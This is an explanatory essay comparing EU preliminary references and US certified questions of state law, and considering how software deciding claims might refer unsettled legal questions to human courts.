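# Preliminary references and certified questions as models for machines that refer new legal issues to human courts

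## Two procedures for asking another court a question of law

A court normally decides every question of law in a case itself, including questions that no earlier decision has settled. Two procedures let it ask another court instead. Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a court in an EU member state can pause a case and ask the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg what a rule of EU law means or whether an EU measure is valid. This request is called a preliminary reference. In the United States, a federal court that must apply state law can send a question about that law, called a certified question, to the state's highest court. In both procedures, the court that asks (the referring court) keeps the case, and the court that replies (the answering court) decides only that question.

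Both procedures are decades old, and their designers had only human judges in mind, but machines may be able to use them too. Software already does part of the routine work of some courts, and a machine that decided ordinary claims by itself would eventually meet a legal question that nobody had answered. Instead of guessing, it could stop, write the question down and pass it to human judges, as these courts do. No published proposal seems to work out this idea in full, so any account of how a machine would refer questions has to be inferred from the documented practice of courts.

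"Referral" here means either procedure, or a machine's passing of a question to a human court. A judge makes a referral before deciding the case, whereas a losing party brings an appeal after the decision, and the higher court can overturn the result. *Remling* (2026), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes Article 267 as a dialogue between one court and another. It starts only if the national court thinks a reference appropriate and necessary, and the parties need not ask for one. The CJEU does not then sit as a court of appeal, because it rules on neither the facts of the case nor national law (Broberg, 2014, *Preliminary References to the European Court of Justice*). A transfer, by contrast, moves the whole case, including the parties and evidence, to another court, and the first court has nothing more to do with it.

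A court refers an open question of law, meaning one that existing authority does not settle. A missing receipt or a judge's doubt about which witness to believe does not raise such a question, because more evidence might resolve it, whereas evidence cannot show what an ambiguous statute means.

### Why the procedures exist

The European procedure exists because courts in 27 states apply the same EU law every day. Without a single interpreter, a regulation could mean one thing in Lisbon and another in Warsaw, and each reading would become settled as local judges followed one another. In *Remling* the CJEU called the procedure the keystone of the EU's judicial system and said its object is uniform interpretation. Under Article 267 of the treaty, in *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, any national court may refer a question if it needs the answer to give judgment. A court of last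 instance, whose decision nobody can appeal under national law, must in principle refer the question unless it is irrelevant, already answered or obvious beyond reasonable doubt (the CILFIT exceptions). The rule is stricter for validity because only the EU's own courts may strike down an EU measure. A national judge may reject an argument that a measure is invalid, but a judge who doubts its validity has to refer.

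American certification addresses a different problem, that of authority. Federal courts hear many disputes that turn on state law, often only because the parties come from different states. Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* in 1938, they have had to apply state law as the state's own courts declare it. The state's supreme court has the final say on what that law means. When it has not yet ruled on a question, the federal judge has to predict what it would say, which is known as an Erie guess.

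The *Cornell Law Review* article *Examining the Power of Federal Courts to Certify Questions of State Law* (2003) calls federal courts' predictions about state law educated guesses at best, and notes that these courts have often ruled on state law only for a state high court to "correct" them later. The correction may come too late for the people in the federal case. Certification lets the federal judge ask the state high court before ruling, and by 2003 most state high courts offered it.

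A machine that decided claims under a state's law seems closer to an American federal court than to a national court in Europe. Like a federal judge, it would have to apply law that it had no authority to make. Disagreement between courthouses would be a smaller worry, since copies of one system would tend to give the same answer everywhere, right or wrong.

### One small claim, sent up twice

An invented dispute shows the sequence. A woman pays 400 euros for a robot vacuum cleaner. A year later, the seller sends out a software update that removes its room-mapping feature, and she wants part of her money back. The seller replies that the machine matched its description on delivery and still cleans floors. Suppose the law requires goods to match what the contract promised, but no court with authority over the rule has decided whether a seller breaks it by removing a feature after delivery.

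Suppose she sues first in Portugal, where the rule comes from an EU directive. Szpunar's *Vade mecum* (2025), a model reference by the First Advocate General of the Court of Justice, also uses a consumer's compensation claim as its example. The judge sees that the outcome depends on how to read the directive. The CJEU's guidance for national courts, *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024), leaves the timing of a reference to the judge but advises waiting until the facts and the legal issues are clear enough to describe, perhaps after hearing both sides. So the judge first establishes what the seller promised and what the update did.

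The judge then writes an order setting out the facts, the national rules and the reasons for doubt. It asks, in terms that someone who hasn't read the file can understand, whether a seller who removes a feature through an update after delivery fails to supply goods that conform to the contract. According to the CJEU's guidance, about ten pages are often enough, and the drafting should be plain because translators must put the request into every official EU language. All the member states receive the request and may comment.

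Sending the order stays the case, which means the case is suspended while the court awaits an answer. The Portuguese judge remains in charge of the case and can still make interim orders, such as requiring the seller to keep the old software available.

The procedure in Luxembourg normally has a written stage and a hearing. Since a 2024 reform, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, has answered references that fall wholly within six listed areas, including customs, value added tax and compensation for delayed or cancelled travel. Consumer sales are not on the list, so the Court of Justice answers the woman's question. Suppose it answers yes, unless the buyer agreed to the removal. Under the CJEU's guidance, the referring court draws the practical consequences, so that court decides whether this buyer agreed and how much a vacuum cleaner is worth without its maps.

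The Court of Justice in Luxembourg sends its ruling back to the Portuguese judge, who reads the contract, finds no consent to the removal, sets a sum and gives judgment. The Court charges no fees, leaves the national judge to decide who pays the parties' costs, and asks for a copy of the final decision.

In the American version of this example, the sale takes place in a US state and the price is in dollars. The rule is now part of that state's warranty law. Federal courts generally hear disputes between citizens of different states only where more than $75,000 is at stake, so the claim would reach federal court only together with others, for example as one of many thousands in a class action against a seller from another state. The federal judge searches the decisions of the state's supreme court and finds cases about broken motors and mislabelled goods, but none about a working product that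 its seller made worse.

The federal judge can make an Erie guess and carry on, or she can certify the question, a choice the Portuguese judge did not have in quite this form. If she certifies, she writes an order with the relevant facts and the question, sends it to the state supreme court and stays the case. The state's judges then decide whether to take the question. If they do, the parties file briefs, there may be a hearing, and the court publishes an opinion on the point of state law but awards no money. The federal judge applies the opinion to the class, resolves any remaining disputes and gives judgment.

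Once the question has been answered, the next buyer whose appliance loses a feature should not need a referral. This is a large part of the appeal for a system that handles claims in bulk, because one answer could settle thousands of files. But neither procedure has a form or a registry for the first step, which is noticing that the old cases are about broken motors and this one is not. Courts rely on a trained judge to notice this, with two lawyers at hand who have every reason to point it out. It is much less certain that software could notice the difference than that it could write the referral order.

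### How close courts had come to an automated adjudicator

An automated adjudicator is software that itself decides disputes or claims. The term excludes a tool that checks documents or drafts text for a judge who then decides, even if the judge nearly always accepts its output. The best-documented court projects of 2026 are tools that assist judges in this way.

A default judgment is the judgment a court gives when a defendant never responds. In Los Angeles debt cases, only 6% of defendants respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the county's Superior Court sends as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year to its staff for review, and that a staff attorney has about four minutes to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements for each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted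 judgment. In 4%, they found defects that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit or missing proof of who owned the debt. In another 10%, the court should have awarded a smaller sum, and in 32%, it should have required the creditor to correct errors first.

The "Default Assistant" uses large language models, AI systems trained on text, to check a case file against a list of legal requirements. It flags any requirement the evidence fails to meet and cites the passages it relied on so that a person can verify its recommendation. Attorneys and judges still make the final decision. In a controlled test with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The result is a proof of concept because the participants were not court staff. However, the students had more time than staff get, which should have made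 the tool's benefit harder to detect.

Lawyers and judges wrote down in advance the requirements that the assistant checks. The software looks for a signed declaration or a date of last payment, and never has to work out what the statute means. An automated adjudicator would most plausibly start with cases like this, where the law is settled and almost all the labour is in the checking. Such a system could run for months without needing to refer anything before a case raises a question that it badly needs to refer.

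Schwartz (2026), a California judge, proposes going further in *The agentic referee*, starting with discovery motions, which concern pretrial disputes over the documents and answers each side must hand over. In the department where she recently presided, the first free date for a motion was more than four months away. Under her plan, both sides could agree to give the dispute to a vetted AI system, which would receive the same papers as the judge and propose a ruling, with reasons, on each request. Either side could object to any part of it, and a judge would then decide the contested points from scratch. She would reserve the most severe sanctions for human judges from the start, and would offer the process only where both sides have lawyers of roughly equal capacity.

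This is still a proposal, and Schwartz insists that humans remain responsible for every decision. Yet where neither side objects, the machine's ruling would in practice settle the matter, perhaps without a judge having studied it, and the "referee" would come close to being an automated adjudicator. Schwartz acknowledges that much of the benefit would vanish if the judge had to verify everything before the parties saw it. The safeguard resembles an appeal more than a referral, since a human judge steps in because a party is unhappy with the result. A new point of law that both lawyers overlooked, or that neither side wanted to pay to argue, could be decided without a judge considering it.

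Arbitration, in which the parties agree to a private decision-maker, leaves more room for experiment. Schwartz describes a process at the American Arbitration Association in which AI analyses the parties' submissions and drafts an award for a human arbitrator to review. Arbitrus.ai, a private service, offers arbitration by software.

Some court systems outside the United States have adopted AI faster. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazilian courts are building their own generative AI for core judicial work, under rules that ban some uses and require safeguards for others. It also reports that in China, software finds similar cases and drafts judgments, and some regional projects offer "robojudges". That term does not make clear whether a human still makes the decision.

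Outsiders often cannot tell whether a judge or a machine decided a case. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that California judges are testing an AI assistant and that litigants will not know whether it is reviewing their case. *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, from Tom's Hardware, concerns an American judge accused by a litigant of doing just that. A federal court upheld the judge's immunity from the lawsuit, which leaves open whether the accusation was true. But if a judge signs a machine's draft without reading it, the machine has in effect made the decision, and no rule about referrals would apply because the judge is officially the one who decided.

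### The worry behind the idea

Without a referral step, a system built on past decisions may freeze the law. Ferrari and colleagues describe predictive AI as using historical data to inform decisions about the future. Such a system may decide the vacuum cleaner claim by matching it to the nearest old case, perhaps one about a broken motor. After ten thousand such claims, this becomes settled practice without any judge having chosen it. Worledge and colleagues cite a related warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof that relying on software that is costly to change can slow legal change in the courts, and they concede that this remains an open problem for their own tool. The danger is not remote, since several Los Angeles judges were already considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay (second-hand evidence) in these same debt cases. The researchers also see a benefit, which is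 that a court with less checking to do has more time to rethink its rules. Referral would try to secure that benefit by leaving settled questions to the machine and sending new ones to people.

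## When a national court must refer to the EU Court of Justice

Under Article 267, a national court "may" refer a question if the parties can appeal its decision, and "shall" refer it if they can't. The court of last instance is usually a supreme court, but it can be a lower court if the case can't be appealed. *Costa v ENEL* (1964), one of the founding cases of EU law, began with an electricity bill of less than 2,000 lire. The sum was too small for an appeal, so a local magistrate in Milan had to refer the question. A claim over a 400-euro vacuum cleaner could also be too small to appeal. Leaving aside whether software could be a "court or tribunal" under the treaty, the small claims that people would hand to a machine first may well be the ones where referral is mandatory.

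In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1977), the Court explained that the duty to refer exists to stop any member state from developing a body of case law that conflicts with EU law. An appeal court can correct a trial judge's mistake, but no higher national court can correct a mistake by a court of last instance, and lower courts tend to follow it.

### Questions of validity

The rule is stricter for questions of validity. In *Foto-Frost* (1987), the Court held that no national court may declare an EU measure invalid. A judge who thinks a measure is invalid must therefore refer the question, even at first instance and even with no doubt about the answer.

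Michal Bobek, then an Advocate General who advised the Court without binding it, explains in *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 15 April 2021* that disagreement among national courts about which EU acts were valid would endanger the unity of the legal order and leave people unsure which rules applied to them. For the same reason, the CILFIT exceptions do not cover questions of validity.

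A designer could copy this rule almost directly by barring an automated adjudicator from ever setting a law aside. A system that referred only when its confidence was low would not follow *Foto-Frost*, because it could be very confident that a regulation was invalid and still have no authority to say so.

### Irrelevant questions and questions already answered

Article 267 contains no exceptions to the duty of courts of last instance to refer questions of EU law, but the Court of Justice added some in *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982). Wool importers were challenging an Italian health inspection levy, relying on a European regulation that banned such charges on certain animal products. The health ministry argued that the regulation so obviously did not cover wool that no reference was needed. The importers replied that a supreme court had to refer the question once somebody had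 raised it. Italy's Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether it was obliged to refer, and the Court identified three situations in which it was not.

A question is irrelevant if no answer could change the outcome. Suppose the buyer of the vacuum cleaner sued after the time limit had expired. She would lose no matter what the directive meant, so the judge would have no reason to refer. Bobek notes that irrelevance may not be a true exception, because the Court would reject an irrelevant question as inadmissible anyway.

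The exception for questions already answered began with *Da Costa* (1963). A Dutch tribunal had referred a question that the Court then answered in *Van Gend en Loos*, a few weeks before it ruled on *Da Costa*. The Court held that an existing interpretation can remove the purpose of the duty to refer. If the Court had already ruled on the vacuum cleaner, a second buyer with a different brand and a higher price would raise a materially identical question, and a court of last instance could decide her case by citing the ruling.

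*CILFIT* extended the exception to questions that are not strictly identical, as long as earlier rulings have dealt with the point of law. Air passengers' claims are an example. An airline need not pay compensation for a cancelled flight if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation. In *Wallentin-Hermann* (2008), the Court defined these as events that are not inherent in the airline's normal activity and are beyond its actual control. National courts later asked about a bird strike, a volcanic eruption that closed part of Europe's airspace, an unruly passenger and a tyre damaged by debris on the runway. If the next case involves a deer on the runway, to use Bobek's example, the national court only has to apply the existing definition to the new facts and does not need a ruling that mentions deer.

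It can be hard to tell whether new facts raise a new legal question. Rulings on motors that were faulty at delivery would not establish whether a seller must leave a working product alone afterwards. A judge who treated the vacuum cleaner's lost maps as a defect, like a broken motor, would be filling that gap in the rule by analogy, and so making new law while believing they were following existing law.

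A national court may always ask the Court of Justice to refine or reconsider an earlier ruling, and Bobek adds that a court of last instance must refer if it wants to depart from one. In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), contractors who cleaned Italian railway stations wanted new questions sent to the Court after it had answered a first set in their case. The Court held that a first reference does not end the duty to refer if the national court still needs an answer to another question.

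### Questions with an obvious answer

The remaining exception, for answers that are obvious beyond reasonable doubt, is often called *acte clair*. Under *CILFIT*, a judge who finds the answer obvious can use this exception only if also convinced that it is just as obvious to courts in the other member states and to the Court of Justice.

In *Consorzio*, the Court of Justice of the European Union kept this test with a small change. Its press release on the judgment, *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), says the matter must be one that "would be" equally obvious to the other courts of last instance and to the Court of Justice. A judge no longer has to consider how every trial court in Europe would react. In *Remling*, the Court of Justice added that national courts must explain why they are convinced, but need not establish in detail that the other courts of last instance and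 the Court of Justice would agree.

A second possible reading does not by itself create reasonable doubt. Lawyers can usually find one, and under the *Consorzio* judgment, a national court may disregard alternatives that it does not find plausible enough given the rule's context and purpose. So the judge has to weigh the competing readings and then estimate whether judges elsewhere would weigh them the same way.

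#### A text that is clear in one language

EU legislation has equal force in 24 languages, and a sentence that is clear in one of them can still misstate the law. Van der Jeught (2026), in *Comparative Law and Language*, describes the prosecution of a Dutch farmer, Endendijk, who had tied up his calves with rope. The Dutch version of a directive on calf welfare regulated "kettingen", or chains, so rope seemed to fall outside it. The German, English, French and Italian versions used general words such as "tether". In 2008 the Court held that a calf is tethered if it is tied by any means. The Dutch court found the farmer guilty but imposed no penalty, partly because his case had helped to clarify the law.

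A Dutch judge who read only the Dutch text could have thought the answer obvious. So could a Romanian judge who read only the Romanian version of the EU rules on state aid, which had "at least three years" where the other language versions had "less than three years". The mistake reversed an exception for small companies, and the EU took more than six years to correct it. In a 2025 judgment on the mistake, the Court accepted that the faulty Romanian wording had been clear and unambiguous.

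In *CILFIT*, the Court said that interpreting EU law involves comparing its language versions. Advocate General Christine Stix-Hackl later warned that checking every version would place an intolerable burden on national courts. In *Consorzio*, the Court accepted that courts of last instance need not check every version, but they must take account of any differences they know about, particularly those that the parties have pointed out and someone has verified. An error like the Romanian one could easily go unnoticed under this rule, since a judge has little reason to open another version when the first one seems clear.

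#### Courts that disagree

The Court of Justice has never treated conflicting decisions as conclusive proof that a point is not obvious, though they look like the best available evidence. In *Intermodal Transports* (2005), it held that a court should take particular care when another country's customs authority has taken a different view, but does not have to refer the question. Two judgments delivered on the same day in September 2015 are harder to reconcile. In *X and van Dijk*, a lower Dutch court had already referred the same question that the Dutch Supreme Court faced. The Court of Justice held that the Supreme Court could still find the answer obvious and did not have to wait for the ruling. In *Ferreira da Silva*, Portuguese courts had disagreed about what counts as the "transfer of a business", and the Court held that Portugal's Supreme Court should have referred the question.

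Bobek suggests that the cases might be distinguished because courts in many countries had struggled with business transfers, whereas the Dutch disagreement seemed confined to the Netherlands. He is not persuaded, since a rule that varies within one country is not uniform across the Union either. Under *Consorzio*, a court of last instance that learns of diverging case law, at home or abroad, must be "particularly vigilant" but may still conclude that there is no reasonable doubt.

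How much doubt triggers the duty to refer can also depend on what the national court is about to do. *Association France Nature Environnement* (2016) concerned judges who wanted to keep an unlawful national measure temporarily in force. Because the power to do so is exceptional and could weaken the primacy of EU law, the Court required them to refer if they had the slightest doubt.

If a national court does not refer a question because it misjudges how the Court of Justice would answer, its state can be found in breach of EU law. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, once declined to follow a ruling about British tax law because it thought the French scheme was different, and it did not refer the point. In *Commission v France* (2018), the Court of Justice found that France had broken EU law, since the Conseil d'État could not have been certain that its reasoning would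 be equally obvious to the EU judges. The evidence was largely that the Court had now reached a different interpretation. This is an uncomfortable way to judge a prediction, because the judges who assessed it were also the ones whose opinion it was supposed to predict.

### Bobek's alternative

In *Consorzio*, Bobek urged the Court to replace much of this. He argued that the exceptions had never matched the purpose of the duty to refer. The duty protects the consistency of case law across the Union, but the *acte clair* exception depends mainly on how sure one judge feels about one case. The doctrine came from France, where in principle only the foreign minister could interpret treaties, but judges could apply a treaty without asking him if they declared it clear. The Court had taken a doctrine that judges used to avoid referring questions and added it to a procedure meant to make them refer.

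Advocate General Bobek also thought the test unworkable. If the *CILFIT* criteria are a checklist, nobody can complete it, and if they are a set of tools, judges can choose whichever suits them. Another Advocate General, Nils Wahl, had compared the chance of finding a true *acte clair* to that of meeting a unicorn. By Bobek's account, almost nobody applies the criteria as written. The French supreme courts often ask whether a question presents a "serious difficulty", and constitutional courts that review refusals to refer mostly look for arbitrary or untenable reasoning. Even the Court of Justice did not work through its own criteria in the later cases. Bobek thought this disobedience kept the system running, because literal compliance would add several zeros to the Court's annual caseload.

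Under his proposal, a court of last instance would have to refer only if the case raised a general issue of interpretation, the rule reasonably allowed more than one reading, and existing rulings did not supply the answer. The judge would have to identify the alternative readings, since doubt alone would not be enough. A general issue is one likely to come up again, whether before the same court or in another country. Applying a settled definition to a deer would not raise one. A court would also have to refer if final judgments conflicted on the same rule, though judges would not have to search foreign case law for conflicts that nobody had mentioned.

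This would have made the duty easier to check, but would have disadvantaged some individual litigants. Bobek accepted that courts could apply a uniform rule differently to similar facts, and some of those results would be wrong with no appeal available. He replied that nobody had ever achieved uniform outcomes, and that the existing test, though it focused on the individual case, gave individuals no right to enforce it.

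The French government also wanted to limit the duty to important questions and those likely to divide courts, while Germany and the European Commission saw no reason to reopen *CILFIT*. In October 2021 the Court kept all three exceptions. Millet (2022), in *Cilfit still fits*, describes the result as tinkering, with a slightly revised test of obviousness and a new duty to give reasons for not referring. *Remling* also left the exceptions unchanged. Hilpold (2026) notes in *Per Aspera ad Astra?* that they look straightforward but are far more complex to apply.

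### What a machine could apply as written

None of these rulings concerned software, so applying them to programs is inference. Relevance is the easiest exception to turn into a procedure. The program decides the case under each possible answer, and if the result never changes, it does not need to refer. This check can fail if the list of possible answers is incomplete. In the vacuum cleaner example, the Court's answer was yes, unless the buyer had agreed to the removal. A program that tried only yes and no would not have checked for an agreement. The check is safest where something else, such as an expired time limit, settles the whole claim.

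Checking whether the Court has already answered a question also requires comparing cases, and software can search every past ruling quickly. But the questions must be *materially* identical, and there is no list of which differences matter. The date on which the vacuum cleaner's feature disappeared matters, but its brand does not. A program can find similar wording without understanding the law's purpose, but it needs some grasp of that purpose to recognize which differences matter.

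A language model could easily compare all 24 language versions of a sentence, which is too great a burden for a judge. It could do so in every case, even where the local text seemed clear, and might have caught "at least three years" long before 2021. There would be little reason to extend to machines the concession that the Court made to human judges in *Consorzio*, that they need not compare every version.

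"Equally obvious to others" is a different kind of requirement because it calls for a prediction about other judges. A program cannot test that prediction by consulting copies of itself. If one model read the directive in 24 languages and reached the same conclusion each time, that would show the model was consistent but reveal little about what a court in Helsinki or Athens would think. Bobek's test would require less prediction, since the program could look for competing readings in the parties' arguments and in final judgments. But a language model can write a passable second reading of almost any sentence, so someone would still have to decide which readings were reasonable.

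Past cases would be poor training data for such a predictor. When a court of last instance finds a point obvious, it decides the point without referring it, and the Court of Justice usually does not rule on whether that decision was right. The Court's published answers come mostly from questions that some judge found doubtful. A program trained on them would see very few cases in which a judge was sure of the answer but the Court would have disagreed, and those are the cases it most needs to learn from.

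## When an American federal court may certify a question

An American federal court never has to refer an open question of state law. Each state sets conditions for the questions its highest court will take, and when a question meets them, the federal court may either certify it or make an Erie guess. Even the US Supreme Court, the nearest American equivalent to a court of last instance, has this choice.

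### The Florida statute

Florida's legislature created the procedure in 1945. Its statute let federal appellate courts send the state's supreme court a question that would determine a case, if the state court's decisions contained no clear controlling precedent. Breland's *Avoiding Rejection* recounts that the Florida court went more than a decade without writing the necessary rules. Nobody seems to have used the statute until the US Supreme Court noticed it in *Clay v. Sun Insurance Office* (1960).

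John Clay had insured his belongings while living in Illinois, then moved to Florida and lost property there in 1955. The policy gave him twelve months to sue after discovering a loss, and he took more than two years. A Florida statute voided such short deadlines, but the federal appeals court held that the Constitution prevented Florida from applying it to a contract made in Illinois. The judges had skipped the easier question of whether the statute covered out-of-state contracts at all. If it didn't, they had no need to decide the constitutional question.

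In 1960, Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Supreme Court, praised the Florida legislature's "rare foresight" in allowing certification and pointed to it as the way to find out whether the statute applied. Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because he expected an "exasperating delay". The appeals court then certified the question, and Florida's judges answered in 1961 that the statute did apply. In 1964, nine years after Clay's loss, the U.S. Supreme Court held that applying it was constitutional.

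Other states were slow to copy Florida. In *Certification Comes of Age*, Ripple and Gallagher (2020) count 4 states with a certification procedure in 1967, 15 in 1976 and 43 by 1995.

### The two conditions

Most states based their certification procedures on the Uniform Certification of Questions of Law Act, a model statute that a national commission of lawyers approved in 1967 and revised in 1995. Under both versions, a court may certify a question only if the answer matters to the case and no controlling precedent already supplies it.

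The commission loosened the first condition in 1995. Under the 1967 text, the question had to be one that "may be determinative of the cause", meaning the whole case. The newer text requires only that the answer may determine an issue in the case. Suppose the buyers of the robot vacuum cleaner claim both that the seller broke its warranty and that its advertising misled them. A ruling on the warranty would settle only one of these issues, but that is enough under the newer text.

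Many states kept the older wording, and their courts disagree about what it means. Some accept a question if one of the possible answers would end the case. Wyoming's supreme court has insisted that the trial court have nothing left to do except apply the answer and enter judgment. The vacuum cleaner question would fail that test, because the federal court would still have to decide whether the buyers had consented and how much they had lost.

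The second condition depends on whose precedent counts. In Florida, New York and Texas, only decisions of the state's highest court count. Arizona and Kansas also count decisions of their intermediate appeal courts, as the 1967 model did. The 1995 version adds statutes and constitutional provisions. A few states, including Georgia and Hawaii, count only "clear" precedent, which leaves more room for argument. The same question, with the same lower-court rulings, can therefore meet the condition in one state but not in another.

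A statute closes a question only if its meaning is plain. Southwick (2025), a judge on the federal Fifth Circuit, sent Mississippi's supreme court a question about an arbitration agreement because its validity turned on an ambiguous state statute that no Mississippi court had addressed. ("Circuit" is the usual name for a federal appeals court, most of which cover several states.)

Old state precedent still controls, even where courts in other states have since rejected similar rules. In the Fourth Circuit's *Wake Chapel Church, Inc. v. Church Mutual Insurance Company, S.I* (2026), an insurer contested a $1.1 million award for a church roof damaged by snow. It argued that snow had to be the predominant cause of the damage. But North Carolina's supreme court had held in 1973 that an "all-risk" policy covers damage with several causes even if the policy excludes one of them. The insurer pointed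 out that California's supreme court had since rejected a similar approach. The federal judges replied that they had to follow North Carolina's court, which had reached a different conclusion.

A federal court also may not certify a question just to find out whether the state court has changed its mind, according to a Seventh Circuit decision that Ripple and Gallagher cite. European judges, by contrast, can always ask the Court of Justice to reconsider a ruling.

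### Permission without a duty

In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), the Supreme Court explained a federal judge's discretion to certify questions. Shareholders of a Florida company had sued in New York over the leaking of confidential earnings forecasts. The federal appeals court in New York thought Florida's supreme court would "probably" follow a New York decision and ruled accordingly. The Supreme Court set the judgment aside and told the appeals court to reconsider whether to certify the question to Florida's supreme court.

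The Court wrote that federal courts did not have to certify a question whenever state law was in doubt, and that the choice rested in their "sound discretion". Certification seemed particularly suitable in this case because the question was new, Florida law was very unsettled, and judges in New York were "outsiders" with little everyday exposure to that law. Because the case raised no constitutional issue, the decision also opened certification to ordinary commercial disputes. Ripple and Gallagher think the decision did more than the model statute to persuade states to adopt the procedure.

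In *McKesson v. Doe* (2020), the Court again sent a case back. A police officer injured by an object that someone threw at a protest in Louisiana had sued the protest's organizer for negligence. The Fifth Circuit predicted that Louisiana law would allow the claim, so it had to decide whether the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, forbade it. The Supreme Court repeated that unsettled state law alone does not require certification. But it held that the Fifth Circuit should have asked the state's courts first, because the issue was novel and called for their judgment, and their answer might make the constitutional question unnecessary to decide.

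So the discretion has limits, though they are hard to state in advance. In *Clay*, *Lehman Brothers* and *McKesson*, the Supreme Court objected to federal judges going ahead without certifying a question, but each time its reasons depended on the particular case.

### What federal judges weigh

Breland collects the factors that the circuits have developed to fill the gap. Most first consider how close the question is. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether existing state authorities are sufficient for a reasoned prediction, while the Tenth asks whether the point is so novel that its judges "feel uncomfortable" deciding it without guidance. They then consider its importance. The First, Second and Ninth Circuits look for policy choices that belong to the state, and the Seventh considers whether the issue will come up again. In the District of Columbia, the question must be of "extreme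 public importance".

Some circuits also weigh whether certification is worth the work and delay. The First Circuit considers how much money is at stake, and the Ninth considers how busy the state court is. The Second considers the case's age and urgency, and the harm that delay would do to other cases waiting on the same point.

Federal judges' habits also limit certification. They rarely certify a question tied to one set of facts, because the answer would help nobody else. The Eighth Circuit is reluctant to grant a request for certification from a party that chose to be in federal court. Judges can often predict the state court's answer from related cases, scholarship or the law of other states. When a buyer's and a seller's standard forms contained conflicting terms, the Seventh Circuit presumed that Illinois would follow the majority of states, as Illinois usually had in similar commercial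 cases.

*Certifying Questions of State Law* (Seron, 1983) gives some idea of which factors matter in practice. It reports survey responses from 49 judges who had taken part in cases where a state court answered a certified question. The need to interpret a new or previously uninterpreted statute carried great weight in 59% of the responses. The strength of the state's interest carried great weight in 47%, and past experience of useful answers in 35%. Because the sample included only judges involved in successful certifications, the survey cannot explain why other judges made an Erie guess instead.

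One of Seron's judges decided a point of state law himself, then discovered that trial judges could also certify questions. He withdrew his order and certified the question to the state's supreme court, which gave the opposite answer to his.

### Oregon's list

The state court then decides for itself whether to answer. Breland finds that most state supreme courts explain little about how they decide. Oregon's gave the fullest explanation in *Western Helicopter Services v. Rogerson Aircraft* (1991), and many other states have borrowed from it, according to Ripple and Gallagher.

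Oregon's court first checks five requirements in the state's statute. An authorized court must have sent the question, it must be a question of law, and the law must be Oregon's. The answer must be one that may determine the case. Finally, it must appear to the federal court that neither Oregon's supreme court nor its court of appeals has supplied a controlling precedent. If any requirement is missing, the court refuses. If all five are present, it considers seven further matters:

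- whether the Oregon judges themselves think that a controlling precedent exists
- whether an answer could spare the federal court a constitutional question
- comity, the respect that state and federal courts owe each other
- how important the question is and how far the answer would reach beyond this case
- whether the parties genuinely dispute the point
- how far the case has progressed, and in particular whether a federal trial judge has issued a pretrial order
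- whether rewording the question would help to resolve the real legal issue

The Oregon judges look for precedent twice because the statute relies on the federal court's view of whether any exists, and that court may have missed a decision. If they find a controlling decision by their own court, they will not ordinarily reconsider it in a certified case. If the decision came from the state court of appeals, they treat the request much like a losing party's petition for review.

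### The same clause under each system

An American federal court may decline to certify a question even when the conditions for certification are met, whereas a European court of last instance must refer a question unless an exception applies. An insurance case shows how much this discretion matters.

In *State Farm v. Pate* (2001), the Pates' car insurance covered them against an unidentified driver only if that driver's vehicle had physically touched theirs. The Pates challenged this "impact clause" under Indiana law. Indiana's supreme court had never ruled on the question, but the state's intermediate courts had upheld such clauses several times over thirty years. The Seventh Circuit saw no reason to think the supreme court would disagree, so it decided the question without certifying it.

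Now suppose that an EU directive governed the clause, that the Court of Justice had not ruled on it, and that the Pates' case had reached a court of last instance in Austria. Thirty years of Austrian appeal decisions would not settle the question, because only the Court of Justice can do that. The Austrian judges could decide the question themselves only if they found the answer obvious in the *CILFIT* sense. If Spanish courts had been striking the same clause down, that finding would be hard to justify, and the judges would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

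Spanish decisions matter to an Austrian judge because both countries apply the same directive. A ruling from Ohio would have told the Seventh Circuit much less, since Ohio's judges interpret Ohio's law. Courts in different states can give opposite answers to similar questions and both be right, which could happen in two current cases. Service members are suing USAA, an insurer for military families, for using their rank or pay grade in its car insurance business. *Ninth Circuit sends USAA rank-based rate case to California's top court* (Romero, 2026) reports that a divided panel certified the dispute, which could bring refunds for nearly 200,000 policyholders. The First Circuit has sent a similar dispute to the highest court of Massachusetts, according to Law360's *1st. Circ. Seeks Mass. Justices' Input On USAA Rate Row*.

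American federal courts sometimes choose to certify questions about unclear insurance clauses to state supreme courts. Law360's *9th Circ. Renews Coverage Suit Under Ariz. 'Fortuity' Test* describes a landlord's claim for $2.7 million in water damage. The claim depended on the meaning of "fortuitous loss", a term that Arizona's supreme court had never defined in an insurance policy until the federal judges asked. Santiago (2026), in *Federal Insurance keeps excess position after Reliance insolvency leaves coverage gap*, reports that Colorado's supreme court answered a certified question from asbestos litigation. It held that an insurer providing a second layer of cover need not step in when the first insurer becomes insolvent.

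The First Circuit also weighs the sum at stake when deciding whether to certify a question, whereas *Costa v ENEL* reached the Court of Justice in Luxembourg over an electricity bill too small to appeal. American practice is closer to the test that Advocate General Bobek proposed for Europe, though he would have made referral compulsory whenever a case met that test.

Because federal judges may guess at state law instead of certifying a question, there is a public record of their wrong guesses. In 1993 the Seventh Circuit predicted that Wisconsin's supreme court would reject an appeal court's broad view of informed consent to medical treatment, but the supreme court adopted that view two years later. Such pairs of predictions and rulings could help to train or test software that predicts a high court's answer, and European records contain few of them. They would be a skewed sample, because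 many guesses never come before the state court.

### How uneven the results are

If judges may choose whether to certify a question, courts will probably differ in how often they do so. A study by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found certification rates of 92%, 49% and 17% in three circuits. Ripple and Gallagher's counts, which come from searching a legal database for certain words, also vary widely between courts and over time.

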